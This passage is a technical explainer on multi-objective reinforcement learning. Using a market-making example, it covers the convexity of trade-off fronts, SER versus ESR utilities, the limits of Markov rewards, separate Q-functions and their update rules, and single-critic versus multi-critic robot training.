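Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this reply. They consider policies that choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The expected returns of these policies form a convex set, so if two combinations of expected returns are achievable, every point on the straight line between them is too. The front therefore has no dents, and every point on it is optimal for some set of non-negative weights. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, an infinite horizon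 with a discount factor below 1, and a user who judges policies by their expected returns.

This works because a policy's expected return on any objective depends only on how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The return is the sum of each of these counts times its reward. The coin-tossing desk's counts are halfway between A's and B's. If the desk hedges on 30% of its discounted visits to some state, another policy can hedge there with probability 0.3 and copy the desk's other frequencies in the same way. That policy has the same counts, and so the same expected profit and inventory, without needing to remember a coin toss.

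It is hard to find such a mix with a weighted sum. At w = 0.6, A, B and every mix of them tie, as they did at the final Lagrange multiplier, and any error in the weight leads to pure A or pure B. Lu and colleagues add that most algorithms favour policies without randomness, which excludes almost the whole front. They address this with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are.

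Suppose an agent's only decision is whether to run A or B each morning, and it receives a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of that choice. Its best plan is to run A on 27% of days at w = 0.59, 50% at 0.6, and 73% at 0.61. Without the bonus, it would switch from never running A to always running it as w passed 0.6. The bonus also distorts the problem by rewarding randomness that the desk may not want. Lu and colleagues found that larger bonuses made training faster and more stable on a simulated hopping robot, but the largest one they tried lowered final performance.

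A single reward can make a random mix of policies tie for best, but it can't make the mix better than every policy in it. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that every single-reward problem has a best policy without randomness, whereas under a constraint the only best policy may be random. If the desk limits its average inventory to 5, the coin toss between A and B earns more than any of the four original policies that meet the limit, yet no single reward makes the coin toss better than both A and B.

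### Average days and single days

The coin toss is less attractive if inventory must stay within 5 in every session. Suppose for simplicity that each policy produces exactly its average profit and inventory every day. The mix then breaks the limit whenever the coin selects A, which is half of all days, while C never breaks it. The convexity proof doesn't apply to a per-session limit because it concerns only averages.

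The SER and ESR criteria express this difference. If rₜ is the vector reward at step t, u is the utility function and E is the average over episodes, the two values of a policy are:

- SER: u(E[Σ γᵗrₜ])
- ESR: E[u(Σ γᵗrₜ)]

SER averages before applying the utility, and ESR averages afterwards. Under the desk's earlier utility, which subtracts 2 from the profit for every unit of inventory above 5, the policies score as follows.

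| Policy | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| A every day | 4 | 4 |
| B every day | 6 | 6 |
| C every day | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 8 | 5 |

Under SER, the coin toss wins because its average inventory is exactly at the limit. Under ESR, it is worth 4 on half the days and 6 on the other half, for an average of 5, so C wins. With a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, so the problem reduces to ordinary single-reward learning, as *AETDICE* (2026) notes.

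A desk whose managers review monthly averages might use SER, but if it pays a penalty for each day over its limit, it should use ESR. Vamplew and Foale (2026) recommend ESR when each individual episode has to be balanced, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes another option: applying the utility to the reward at every step and adding up the results. This suits combinations that are harmful the moment they occur. If a regulator's limit applies minute by minute, the designer can subtract a penalty for every minute inventory is above 5, scaled so that a full day at 8 loses 6 points. A then scores 4 if it holds 8 all day, while B scores 6 and C scores 7.5. An ordinary agent with a single reward would now choose C.

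No weighted sum of profit and average inventory selects C, but a weighted sum of profit and *excess* inventory does. A reward engineer who thinks of measuring the excess can therefore get the policy they want without a multi-objective method.

### Utilities that are not weighted sums

A user who wants no objective to do badly can define a policy's utility as its lowest score, once the scores are on a common scale. With the normalised scores from the previous section, A has 1 on profit and 0 on inventory, B has 0 and 1, and C has 0.375 and 0.5. The minimum is 0 for A and B and 0.375 for C. The coin toss averages 0.5 on both objectives, so it wins under SER with a minimum of 0.5. Under ESR its utility is 0, because it gets 0 on one of the two objectives every day.

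For the SER version, the user can ask for the smallest objective to be as large as possible, and a program can still use a weighted sum by working out the weights itself. The method in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searches for the weights that make the best achievable weighted sum as low as possible. That best sum is a convex function of the weights, so the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. In the example, the best sum is 1 when all the weight is on one objective and falls to 0.5 when the weights are equal, which matches the value of the coin toss.

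The Chebyshev function measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point that combines the best value of each objective. For each objective, it multiplies the shortfall by a weight, and the policy's score is the largest of these products:

maxᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ − zᵢ|

Here fᵢ is the policy's value on objective i and zᵢ is the ideal value. A lower score is better. The ideal point in the example is a profit of 10 and an inventory of 2. Policy A misses it by 0 and 6, B by 4 and 0, and C by 2.5 and 3. With weights of 0.5, the scores are 3, 2 and 1.5, so C is the best of the three.

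Van Moffaert and colleagues built this function into Q-learning. The agent keeps a separate Q-value for each objective and picks the action with the lowest Chebyshev score, using the best values seen so far, plus a small constant, as the ideal point. When they varied the weights on Deep Sea Treasure, the Chebyshev policies had an average hypervolume of 938, compared with 762 for weighted sums. On a three-objective problem, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the figures were 23.0 million and 15.7 million.

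Those gains are clear, but Lu and colleagues note that the Chebyshev function loses its main advantage once policies can be random. A desk that runs A on 40% of days averages a profit of 7.6 and an inventory of 4.4. It falls short of the ideal by 2.4 on each objective, for a score of 1.2, and beats C on both objectives. The Chebyshev function also shares a weakness with thresholds, which is that Q-values leave out the rewards already received.

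Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation. If we leave out the risk-free rate, the inventory penalty more than doubled this ratio for the cash flows in Cheridito and Weiss's first simulated market, from 7.95 / 8.20 = 0.97 to 6.03 / 2.81 = 2.15.

The Sharpe ratio is neither a weighted sum nor an ESR utility. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that ESR covers only quantities that are the average of some function of the outcome. Suppose a cautious strategy has an average daily profit of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a bold one has an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Both have a Sharpe ratio of 10. If the ratio were an average over days, tossing a coin each day to choose between them would also give 10. But the coin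 toss gives an average profit of 5.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.56, mostly because the two strategies earn such different amounts, so the ratio is only about 1.2.

A desk can still treat the Sharpe ratio as an SER problem with two objectives, the day's profit and its square. Their averages determine the standard deviation, and therefore the ratio.

### What a single reward can rank

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task with several objectives as a ranking of all policies based on each policy's expected return on each objective. A single Markov reward expresses the task if it ranks every policy in the same order, with the environment, states and discount factor unchanged. They prove that this is possible only if the ranking is that of a weighted sum of the expected returns.

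The proof uses the same visit counts as before. In outline:

1. Under any Markov reward, a policy's expected return is each visit count times its reward, added up, so it is a linear function of the counts.
2. Suppose some single reward reproduces the ranking. If two policies have the same expected profit and the same expected inventory, they tie in the ranking, so the single reward must give them equal returns.
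3. The counts of all policies fill a region with an interior. From a point inside it, the counts can shift slightly in any direction that the environment allows, for instance towards more hedging in the morning and less in the afternoon. If such a shift leaves profit and inventory unchanged, it must also leave the single reward's return unchanged.
4. By linear algebra, a linear function that ignores every shift that profit and inventory both ignore must be a weighted sum of the two.

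Skalse and Abate compare their result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group maximises an expected utility, and that the group does too. He showed that if the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

The result means that a weighted sum cannot express the minimum, strict priorities, or a reward maximised subject to a limit on an average, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. The Lagrangian method did turn a limit of 5 on average inventory into a weight of 2/3, and that weight makes the best mix optimal, in a tie with A and B. But it ranks the other policies in the wrong order. It gives A and B 4.67 each and C only 4.17, although A breaks the limit and C is better than B under it.

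Skalse and Abate agree that a suitable reward always exists if it only has to make one chosen policy optimal and that policy involves no randomness. The reward gives 0 for the action the policy would take in each state and −1 for any other. This reward would select C, but only a designer who already had C could write it down. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter definition, which requires the reward to put every policy in the right order, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does produce.

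That is a good argument for ranking plausible policies correctly, but the order of two terrible policies doesn't matter. The theorem also assumes that the user's ranking depends only on the averages of the listed objectives. A designer can sometimes get around the theorem by changing the list, as the excess-inventory example shows.

Skalse and Abate also prove a result about risk. Many people would prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a concave utility, under which each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the utility is the square root of the return, the certain return is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. A designer might try to capture this preference with a new Markov reward whose return is always the square root of the old one.

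If the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, no such reward exists. Any Markov reward that ranks all conceivable trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in the same order as the old reward must have a return equal to the old return times a positive constant, plus another constant. This also rules out logarithmic, exponential and quadratic utilities.

The proof considers trajectories made of only two kinds of step, X and Y. With a discount factor of 0.5, the steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. Depending on when X occurs, its share of that total can be anything from zero (always Y) to all of it (always X), just as binary digits can write any number. If X occurs only at the first and third steps, for example, its share is 1.25 out of 2. The old and new returns are both linear in these shares, and the same trajectories must tie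 under both. Applying this to every pair of steps rules out a curved relationship between the two returns, such as a square root.

The word "conceivable" matters because many of these trajectories can't happen in a given environment. Skalse and Abate concede that a reward can express a curved utility in an environment where only one history leads to each state, but object that the designer would need to know the environment in detail to construct it. Adding the running total of past rewards to the state is easier. The agent can then receive the change in utility at each step, as in the earlier example, where it received 4 for the morning and −2 for the afternoon. *It's a matter of timescale* makes the general point that memory can always become part of the state.

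A single reward that takes the past into account can express ESR utilities, but it can't express every SER utility. However much of the past the reward uses, a coin toss between A and B scores the average of their scores, so it can never rank above both. Under SER, the desk's utility does rank it above both, at 8 against 4 and 6. Bowling and colleagues would answer that such a preference violates their independence condition and so isn't a goal in their sense. That answer may be of little use to a desk that is judged on its monthly averages.

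### Agents that need their rewards after training

Vamplew and Foale use a small example to show why an agent with a nonlinear utility has to remember its rewards. There are two objectives, the utility is the smaller of their total rewards, and the criterion is ESR. The agent's first action gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. In that state, the agent chooses between two actions, here called Left, which gives (4, 0), and Right, which gives (0, 4). The episode then ends.

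| First reward | Action | Total | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | Left | (8, 0) | 0 |
| (4, 0) | Right | (4, 4) | 4 |
| (0, 4) | Left | (4, 4) | 4 |
| (0, 4) | Right | (0, 8) | 0 |

An agent that remembers its first reward picks the action that pays the other objective, and gets 4 every time. An agent that sees only the current state can't tell the two cases apart. Whether it always goes Left, always goes Right or chooses at random, it is wrong half the time and averages 2. (Under SER, choosing at random would be good enough. The average total is then (4, 4), which has a utility of 4, even though half the episodes end with nothing on one objective.)

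The usual solution is an augmented state, which combines the ordinary state with the discounted sum of the rewards so far. This isn't needed if nothing is random or if rewards arrive only at the end of the episode, because the agent then has the same total every time it reaches a given state. Even then, some methods based on Q-values use the running total to choose actions.

Vamplew and Foale describe a practical consequence that they say earlier work had overlooked. An agent with an augmented state must keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, because its policy takes the running total as an input. An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it is learning, so engineers can switch the reward signal off once its policy is fixed.

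The need for the running total comes from the nonlinear utility, although they present it as a difference between multi-objective and single-objective learning. A multi-objective agent that uses a weighted sum doesn't need the total, but a single-objective agent that maximises the square root of its daily profit does, because whether a gamble is worth taking at noon depends on how much the agent has already earned.

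A trading agent can easily meet the requirement. Vamplew and Foale name online financial trading as a domain where the rewards remain available in deployment, because it is digital there as well as in training. A market maker's records show its cash, holdings and the current prices, so it can calculate profit and inventory at every step, as it would probably do anyway for its accounts.

Rewards are harder to calculate on deployed robots. Vamplew and Foale cite robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. These robots act on camera images, but calculating their rewards required extra equipment such as thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers. An ordinary agent needs that equipment only during training, but an agent with an augmented state would also need it after deployment. If a reward sensor failed, that agent could no longer follow its policy properly,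 even with its cameras still working. Training in simulation raises a similar problem, because a simulator can calculate rewards from internal variables that no sensor measures in the real world. A real walking robot could probably calculate its energy use from its motor commands, but it would have to estimate its forward speed, which is known exactly in simulation.

As a substitute, Vamplew and Foale suggest a reward model, a program that learns during training to predict the reward for each step. This is easier than learning a reward from human preferences, since the true rewards are available as examples. But the model predicts averages, so in the small example it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, although the true reward is always (4, 0) or (0, 4). An agent trained on true rewards would never have seen a running total of (2, 2), and no policy could recover the missing information,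 so the average utility would fall from 4 to 2.

The best policy may therefore change when the true rewards are unavailable. In an extended version of the example, the agent can take a safe route with a guaranteed total of (3, 3) instead of gambling. It should gamble and get 4 if it has the true rewards, but take the safe route and get 3 if it has only predicted ones. If engineers know that a robot will have no reward signal once deployed, Vamplew and Foale advise them to train the reward model first and then train the agent on its predictions, so that the agent learns to choose the safe route.

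## How separate value functions are learned and combined

An agent with separate rewards usually learns one Q-function for each objective and combines their values when it chooses an action. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the original analysis of this design. Each objective has its own learning program, which passes a value for every available action to a central arbitrator. The arbitrator adds up the values and picks the action with the highest total. If the objectives have different weights, it multiplies each value by its weight first. (The multi-objective market maker in Fernández Vicente's thesis follows the same idea, with one network for profit and another for inventory.)

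Russell and Zimdars prefer a design in which each program reports a value for every action to one in which it only recommends an action. Suppose a market maker can hedge none, half or all of its stock, and these options are worth 5, 4 and 0 for profit and 0, 4 and 5 for inventory. If each program recommended only its best action, the arbitrator would have to choose between hedging nothing and hedging everything. Given the values, the arbitrator can add them and find that hedging half is best, with a total of 8 against 5 for either extreme.

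### The weighted total has the same goal

For a fixed policy, the weighted total of the separate Q-functions equals the Q-function of the weighted reward. With two objectives, the derivation takes three lines:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (w₁r₁ₜ + w₂r₂ₜ)]

= w₁ E[Σ γᵗ r₁ₜ] + w₂ E[Σ γᵗ r₂ₜ]

= w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a)

The second line follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a fixed weight can move outside an average. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves the same identity for any finite number of objectives.

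Suppose an episode has two steps, with profits of 1 and 2 and inventory rewards of −3 and −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the profit return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the inventory return is −3 − 0.9 × 1 = −3.9. Weighting each return by 0.5 and adding them gives −0.55. Weighting the rewards first gives combined rewards of −1 and 0.5, and their return is also −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.55.

The identity holds only if all the Q-functions describe the same policy and use the same discount factor. The utility must also be a weighted sum, although each reward can be a nonlinear measurement, such as inventory above 5. A sum normally can't express strict priorities, so *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) transforms the rewards and Q-functions before adding them.

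An agent that uses a fixed weighted sum of separate Q-functions has the same best policy as an agent trained on the hand-weighted reward. If it performs better, it must be because it learns more easily, since both agents have the same goal. Changing the weights still requires more training, or a policy trained in advance to accept any weights.

### Two ways to update the values

The Q-learning update uses the value of the best action in the next state. With several objectives, there are two ways to define "best". In a separate update, each Q-function uses the action that is best for its own objective. In a joint update, all of them use the action with the highest weighted total, which is the one the agent would choose. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets out both formulas. With weights added, the value that Q-function k moves towards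 is:

- Separate: rₖ + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′)
- Joint: rₖ + γ Qₖ(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action that maximises Σ wⱼQⱼ(s′, a′)

Suppose an agent can stop and receive (0.6, 0.6), or continue to a state where it must choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1). There is no discounting, and each objective has a weight of 0.5.

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
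| Continue, separate update | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Continue, joint update | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The separate update values continuing at 1.0 because each Q-function assumes the next action that is best for its own objective. No single action achieves both outcomes, so the agent continues and gets only 0.5. The joint update makes both Q-functions use the same next action. The two actions tie here, so either one gives continuing a value of 0.5, and the agent correctly stops.

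More training doesn't fix the separate update. Each Q-function correctly predicts the return if its objective alone determined every later action, but the agent's actions depend on all the objectives. Russell and Zimdars call this problem the "illusion of control". In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) explain that the separate update adds up the maxima when it should take the maximum of the sum. The result is too high in states where the objectives have different best actions, which are the states where a trade-off matters.

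The error can also keep an agent from ever acting. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can wait, collect a reward for one objective, or collect a reward for the other, and collecting either ends the episode. If both rewards are 1 and the agent adds up the values, collecting one is worth 1, while waiting seems to be worth 2γ, or 1.8 at a discount factor γ of 0.9. The agent therefore waits, and it faces the same choice at the next step. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. A market maker could put off hedging in much the same way if its inventory values always assumed that it would hedge at the next step and its profit values assumed that it never would.

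A low enough discount factor γ removes some attractors. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent with n actions has no attractors when γ is at most 1/(n − 1), provided that every move is predictable and reversible and no reward is negative. For an agent that can move in four directions, the limit is 1/3. But at that limit, a reward five steps away counts for only 0.4% of its value, so the agent becomes very short-sighted.

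The joint update avoids the problem without this cost. Russell and Zimdars found that the overall policy is optimal if each program learns by Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that uses the next action the agent actually takes. Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for the joint update above, provided that every Q-function sees the full state. Multiplying each update by its weight and adding them up changes the weighted total by

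α [Σ wₖrₖ + γ max Σ wₖQₖ(s′, a′) − Σ wₖQₖ(s, a)]

which is ordinary Q-learning on the weighted reward. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) relies on this equivalence to train a robot whose separate values help explain its actions. It also means that two agents using tables of values, one with separate values and one with a single weighted reward, will always make the same choices if they start from the same values and learn from the same experience at the same rate. Separation can speed up learning only if something else differs, such as how a neural network generalises or how much of the state each Q-function needs.

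Giving each Q-function only part of the state can greatly reduce the number of states it has to cover. Laroche and colleagues tested the updates on a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions, two ghosts and about 10²⁸ states. A Q-function for one fruit needs only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there, which gives 76 × 2 = 152 states. That information isn't enough to predict the agent's next action, so the joint update is no longer guaranteed to converge, although it did in all their experiments.

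With the separate update and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the factor to 0.4 made its play nearly optimal, and so did using the joint update at 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the joint update did better than the separate one even when its noise had 100 times the variance, because an agent with a low discount factor could no longer detect distant fruit.

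### Accepting a wrong value that is easier to learn

The separate update aims at the wrong values, but van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) chose it deliberately for one version of their method in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. Their network has shared lower layers and a separate output, or head, for each part of the reward. They argue that the correct value function can be too complicated for a network to learn well, in which case a simpler function may lead to better behaviour even though its best policy isn't optimal.

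Laroche and colleagues tested this idea with supervised learning instead of trial and error. They gave a network 1,000 positions on a small grid with five fruits, along with the correct values. The optimal value depends on the best order in which to visit all the fruits, while the separate values depend only on the distance to each one. A perfect network would do much better with the optimal values, but the actual network learned the separate values more easily, even when it predicted only their total. It learned faster still when it predicted each one. Separate values can therefore help by simplifying the target and giving the network more detailed feedback.

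Van Seijen and colleagues compared their hybrid architecture with a DQN on a similar task, with fruit at five of ten possible locations. Both agents used the same network, but the DQN computed one error on the total value, while the hybrid agent computed a separate error at each of the ten heads. The hybrid agent learned clearly better. Limiting each head to the agent's position and its own fruit improved the hybrid agent further, but the DQN did worse with the same restricted network.

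The best hybrid agent in this test replaced the separate and joint updates with one in which the heads predicted the rewards that would follow if the agent moved at random after its next action. These predictions add up correctly because they are all based on the same random policy. The agent then chose the action with the highest total. This works surprisingly well for collecting fruit but less well near danger. Laroche and colleagues note that such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge, because someone walking at random would probably fall off.

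On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the hybrid agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier learning method. From random starting points it scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 and 2,251. But van Seijen and colleagues also gave the agent a lot of knowledge about the game. It extracted each object's position from the screen, learned nearly 1,800 value functions for locations in the mazes, and had special heads for exploration. A standard agent with similar information about object positions scored only 2,423, so this information alone doesn't explain the result, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the rewards.

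The hybrid agent also needed hand-tuned weights. Van Seijen and colleagues first gave contact with a ghost a weight of −1,000. The agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse, because the danger from ghosts outweighed the value of the last few pellets in a level. They solved this by rescaling the combined value of everything that earns points to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10. Separate values made it easy to rescale one part of the total, but someone still had to decide how to trade off points against the risk from ghosts.

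### Several values in an actor-critic

A robot can't compare the total value of every action, because a joint torque can be any number in a range. Many robots therefore use actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted a widely used method called soft actor-critic (SAC). Their critic has one output for each part of the reward, and the actor learns from their weighted total. The critic evaluates the actor's policy, so the illusion of control doesn't arise.

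The simplest version of SAC with separate value functions did significantly worse than ordinary SAC. One reason was that SAC guards against overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Suppose the first critic predicts 5 for profit and −3 for inventory, and the second predicts 4 and −1, for totals of 2 and 3. Taking the lower number for each objective gives 4 and −3, a total of 1, which is lower than either critic's total. MacGlashan and colleagues instead use both numbers from the critic with the lower total, here 5 and −3.

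The other problem was conflicting gradients. A gradient shows how to change a network's parameters to reduce an error, and the critic's outputs share many parameters. Suppose the profit error calls for changing two of them in the direction (4, 1), and the inventory error for (−2, 1). The average direction is (1, 1). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the products shows approximately how much this direction reduces each error. The result is 4 + 1 = 5 for profit and −2 + 1 = −1 for inventory, so the inventory prediction gets worse. Weighting profit by one third and inventory by two thirds instead gives the direction (0, 1), which improves both predictions.

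MacGlashan and colleagues use CAGrad, which reweights the gradients to help whichever prediction would improve least. These weights affect only how the critic learns to predict, so the desk's trade-off between profit and inventory stays the same.

With both changes, the method slightly outperformed SAC overall on eight simulated control tasks, although its scores varied more. It did significantly better on one task, in which a two-legged robot crosses obstacles. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, the version without CAGrad did worst because of severe gradient conflicts. MacGlashan and colleagues aimed only to match SAC and make no strong claim about when their method will beat it. Their results suggest that learning several values is harder than learning one, and that good engineering can remove most of that disadvantage.

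### What separate values reveal when debugging

MacGlashan and colleagues recommend separate values mainly for finding out why an agent behaves badly. They measure each objective's influence, or how much the agent's preferred change in its action would differ without that objective. A large value doesn't always mean a large influence. If a market maker expects to earn 50 from the spread whether or not it hedges, that 50 has no influence on its hedging, but a small difference in the inventory objective's value could determine whether it hedges.

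One of their examples uses Lunar Lander, the spacecraft simulation from the earlier study of reward tuning. They compared the predicted return for each part of the reward with the actual return. Most predictions matched well, but near the end of an episode the prediction for the landing bonus stayed flat while the actual return changed. This happened because the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. The predictions improved greatly once the observations included how long the spacecraft had been still. With only a prediction of the total return, they would have seen an error but not that it came from the landing bonus.

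In the obstacle-crossing task, the robot often stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the learned values predicted almost no forward progress. MacGlashan and colleagues reduced the weight on falling to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the robot moved forward significantly more early in training. Knox and colleagues gave similar advice about crash penalties for self-driving cars, but here the separate values gave the engineers direct evidence that the penalty was the problem.

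These tasks are well-known benchmarks on which the method eventually learns good policies without any of these fixes. The examples show that the diagnosis is possible but don't measure how much time it would save on a new problem. The values are also only the agent's estimates. In Lunar Lander, the agent predicted some positive values for the crash penalty, which can never be positive. Forcing these predictions to be negative made them easier to read but didn't improve the policy.

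### Limiting influence instead of setting weights

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, keep a Q-function for each objective but never add the values together. Their method, multi-objective MPO (MPO stands for maximum a posteriori policy optimization), replaces each weight with a limit on how far an objective can move the policy in one round of training. Each round has three steps:

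1. The program estimates a Q-function for each objective under the current policy.
2. For each objective k, it calculates new action probabilities that favour actions with high values. These can differ from the current probabilities by no more than a limit εₖ, on average over the states.
3. It trains one new policy to match all these sets of probabilities as closely as possible, while also limiting the overall change.

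The formula for the second step is

qₖ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a) / ηₖ)

Here π is the current policy, and the program sets the temperature ηₖ so that the change, measured by KL divergence, stays within εₖ. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose a market maker is equally likely to hold its stock or hedge it. Holding is better for profit, whose limit of 0.11 allows a shift to 73% hold and 27% hedge. Hedging is better for inventory, whose limit of 0.02 allows a shift to 40% hold and 60% hedge. If we ignore the limit on the overall change, the new policy is the average of the two, about 57% hold and 43% hedge.

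If a programmer measures profit in cents instead of dollars, the profit values and the temperature both become 100 times as large, so the probabilities don't change. In a weighted sum with the same weights, profit would count 100 times as much. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that this makes the limits more intuitive than weights, because a designer doesn't need to know the size of each reward. An objective with a larger limit has more influence, and one with a limit of zero has none.

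This advantage is also a drawback, because profit in the example moves the policy just as far whether hedging costs $4,000 or $4. (With many states, the relative size of the stakes in each state still matters, because the limit applies to the average across states.) A desk that knows it will pay $667 to avoid holding a hundred shares can put that rate into a weighted sum, but has no direct way to express it as a limit on influence. The limits restrict how much each objective changes the policy and, unlike a cap on inventory, don't guarantee any particular result.

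Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that their method found every Pareto-optimal policy on a popular benchmark when they varied the limits, and that it outperformed weighted sums on several difficult control tasks with simulated and real robots. The linear identity doesn't apply here because the method combines probabilities instead of values. Its gains could therefore come from reaching different trade-offs as well as from easier learning.

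### One critic or several on a robot

Recent work on walking robots tests more directly whether separate values make learning easier. Many of these robots train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted. The difference between the result and the prediction is the action's advantage. When each group of rewards has its own critic, each group also has its own advantage. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), for example, computes a policy gradient from each advantage and adds the gradients.

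*Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) uses four critics: one for the main task, one for style, one for further regularising the motion, and one for staying upright after standing up. The paper reports that a single critic made it hard to learn effective ways of standing up.

In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025), a legged robot had to walk while controlling an arm. The researchers changed only the critic, keeping the same rewards and weights. The robot learned both tasks when trained with several critics. With just one, it followed the arm commands slightly more accurately but stood still whenever it was told to walk.

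By the linear identity, both versions should have the same best policy, so the single critic's failure looks like a failure of learning. But if the program rescales each critic's advantages before adding them, the rescaling could also explain the difference. Suppose the advantages for walking typically vary by 0.1 and those for the arm by 1. Rescaling both to the same spread makes walking count ten times as much relative to the arm, even with the same weights in the code. An engineer with one critic might get a similar benefit by raising the weight on walking, so a fair test has to match the scaling as well as the weights.

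Sometimes the main benefit of using several critics is faster learning. In *Embrace Collisions* (2025), a humanoid learned movements in which different parts of its body touch the ground. Training with several critics was faster and gave a higher success rate. Training with a single critic eventually reached similar performance, but the humanoid's movements had sudden spikes in joint acceleration. The paper attributes the single critic's difficulty to the reward for following a motion, which is discrete and disrupts learning when mixed with the other rewards.

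*TactileStep* (2026) gives detailed figures for a similar comparison. Its humanoid uses one critic for frequent rewards and another for rare ones, and the researchers compared it in simulation with a single-critic version that had the same reward terms and training budget. Lower landing forces are better, as is having more of the sole in contact with the ground.

| Terrain | Landing force, two critics (N) | Landing force, one critic (N) | Sole contact, two critics | Sole contact, one critic |
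|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 278 | 307 | 0.929 | 0.824 |
| Slope | 297 | 336 | 0.805 | 0.635 |
| Stairs down | 321 | 580 | 0.545 | 0.516 |
| Stairs up | 304 | 403 | 0.536 | 0.488 |
| Drop from platform | 311 | 334 | – | – |
| Step onto platform | 311 | 421 | – | – |

Two critics did better than one on every terrain, reducing the landing force by 45% going down stairs but by only 7% when dropping from a platform. The results fit the idea that a single critic predicts rare rewards poorly when they are mixed in with frequent ones.

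All these papers use several critics in their own controllers. If their engineers tuned the rewards with that setup, the single-critic versions started at a disadvantage. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) is unusually careful about this comparison. A Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk and reach for targets achieved a validated reach rate of 65.2% with two critics and 53.8% with one. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the two runs also differed in the PPO update, the training curriculum, the arm and finger controls, and the reward weights. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the extra critic caused the improvement, and it specifies an experiment that would change only the critic.

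## Can one training process offer many trade-offs?

Changing the weights may require a different policy, so a program that offers a choice of trade-offs has to learn either several policies or one policy whose behaviour changes with the weights.

### One training run per weight

The simplest method is to choose several sets of weights, train a separate agent on each weighted sum, and keep the policies that no other policy dominates. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives take 11 runs, three take 66, four take 286 and six take 3,003. Each of Fernández Vicente's market makers took about 612,000 network updates to train. At that rate, 11 runs need about 6.7 million updates and 3,003 runs need about 1.8 billion.

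Many of these runs repeat a policy that another run already produced. In the market-making example, eleven runs produce only two policies, because the best policy switches from B to A at a weight of 0.6.

Optimistic linear support chooses the weights more carefully. It would start with weights of 0 and 1 on profit, find B and A, and calculate that they tie at 0.6. Assuming each run finds the best policy for its weight, if a third run at 0.6 finds nothing that scores above 2.8, no other policy can beat both A and B at any weight, so the search can stop. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) notes that calculating the weights at which policies tie becomes intractable with more than three objectives.

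Starting each run from the finished policy for a neighbouring weight can also save time. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with separate runs on five simulated robots. Reusing policies gave a larger hypervolume on three robots and a smaller one on two, so it doesn't always improve the results.

### One network that takes the weights as input

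A weight-conditioned policy replaces the list of agents with a single one. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train it as follows:

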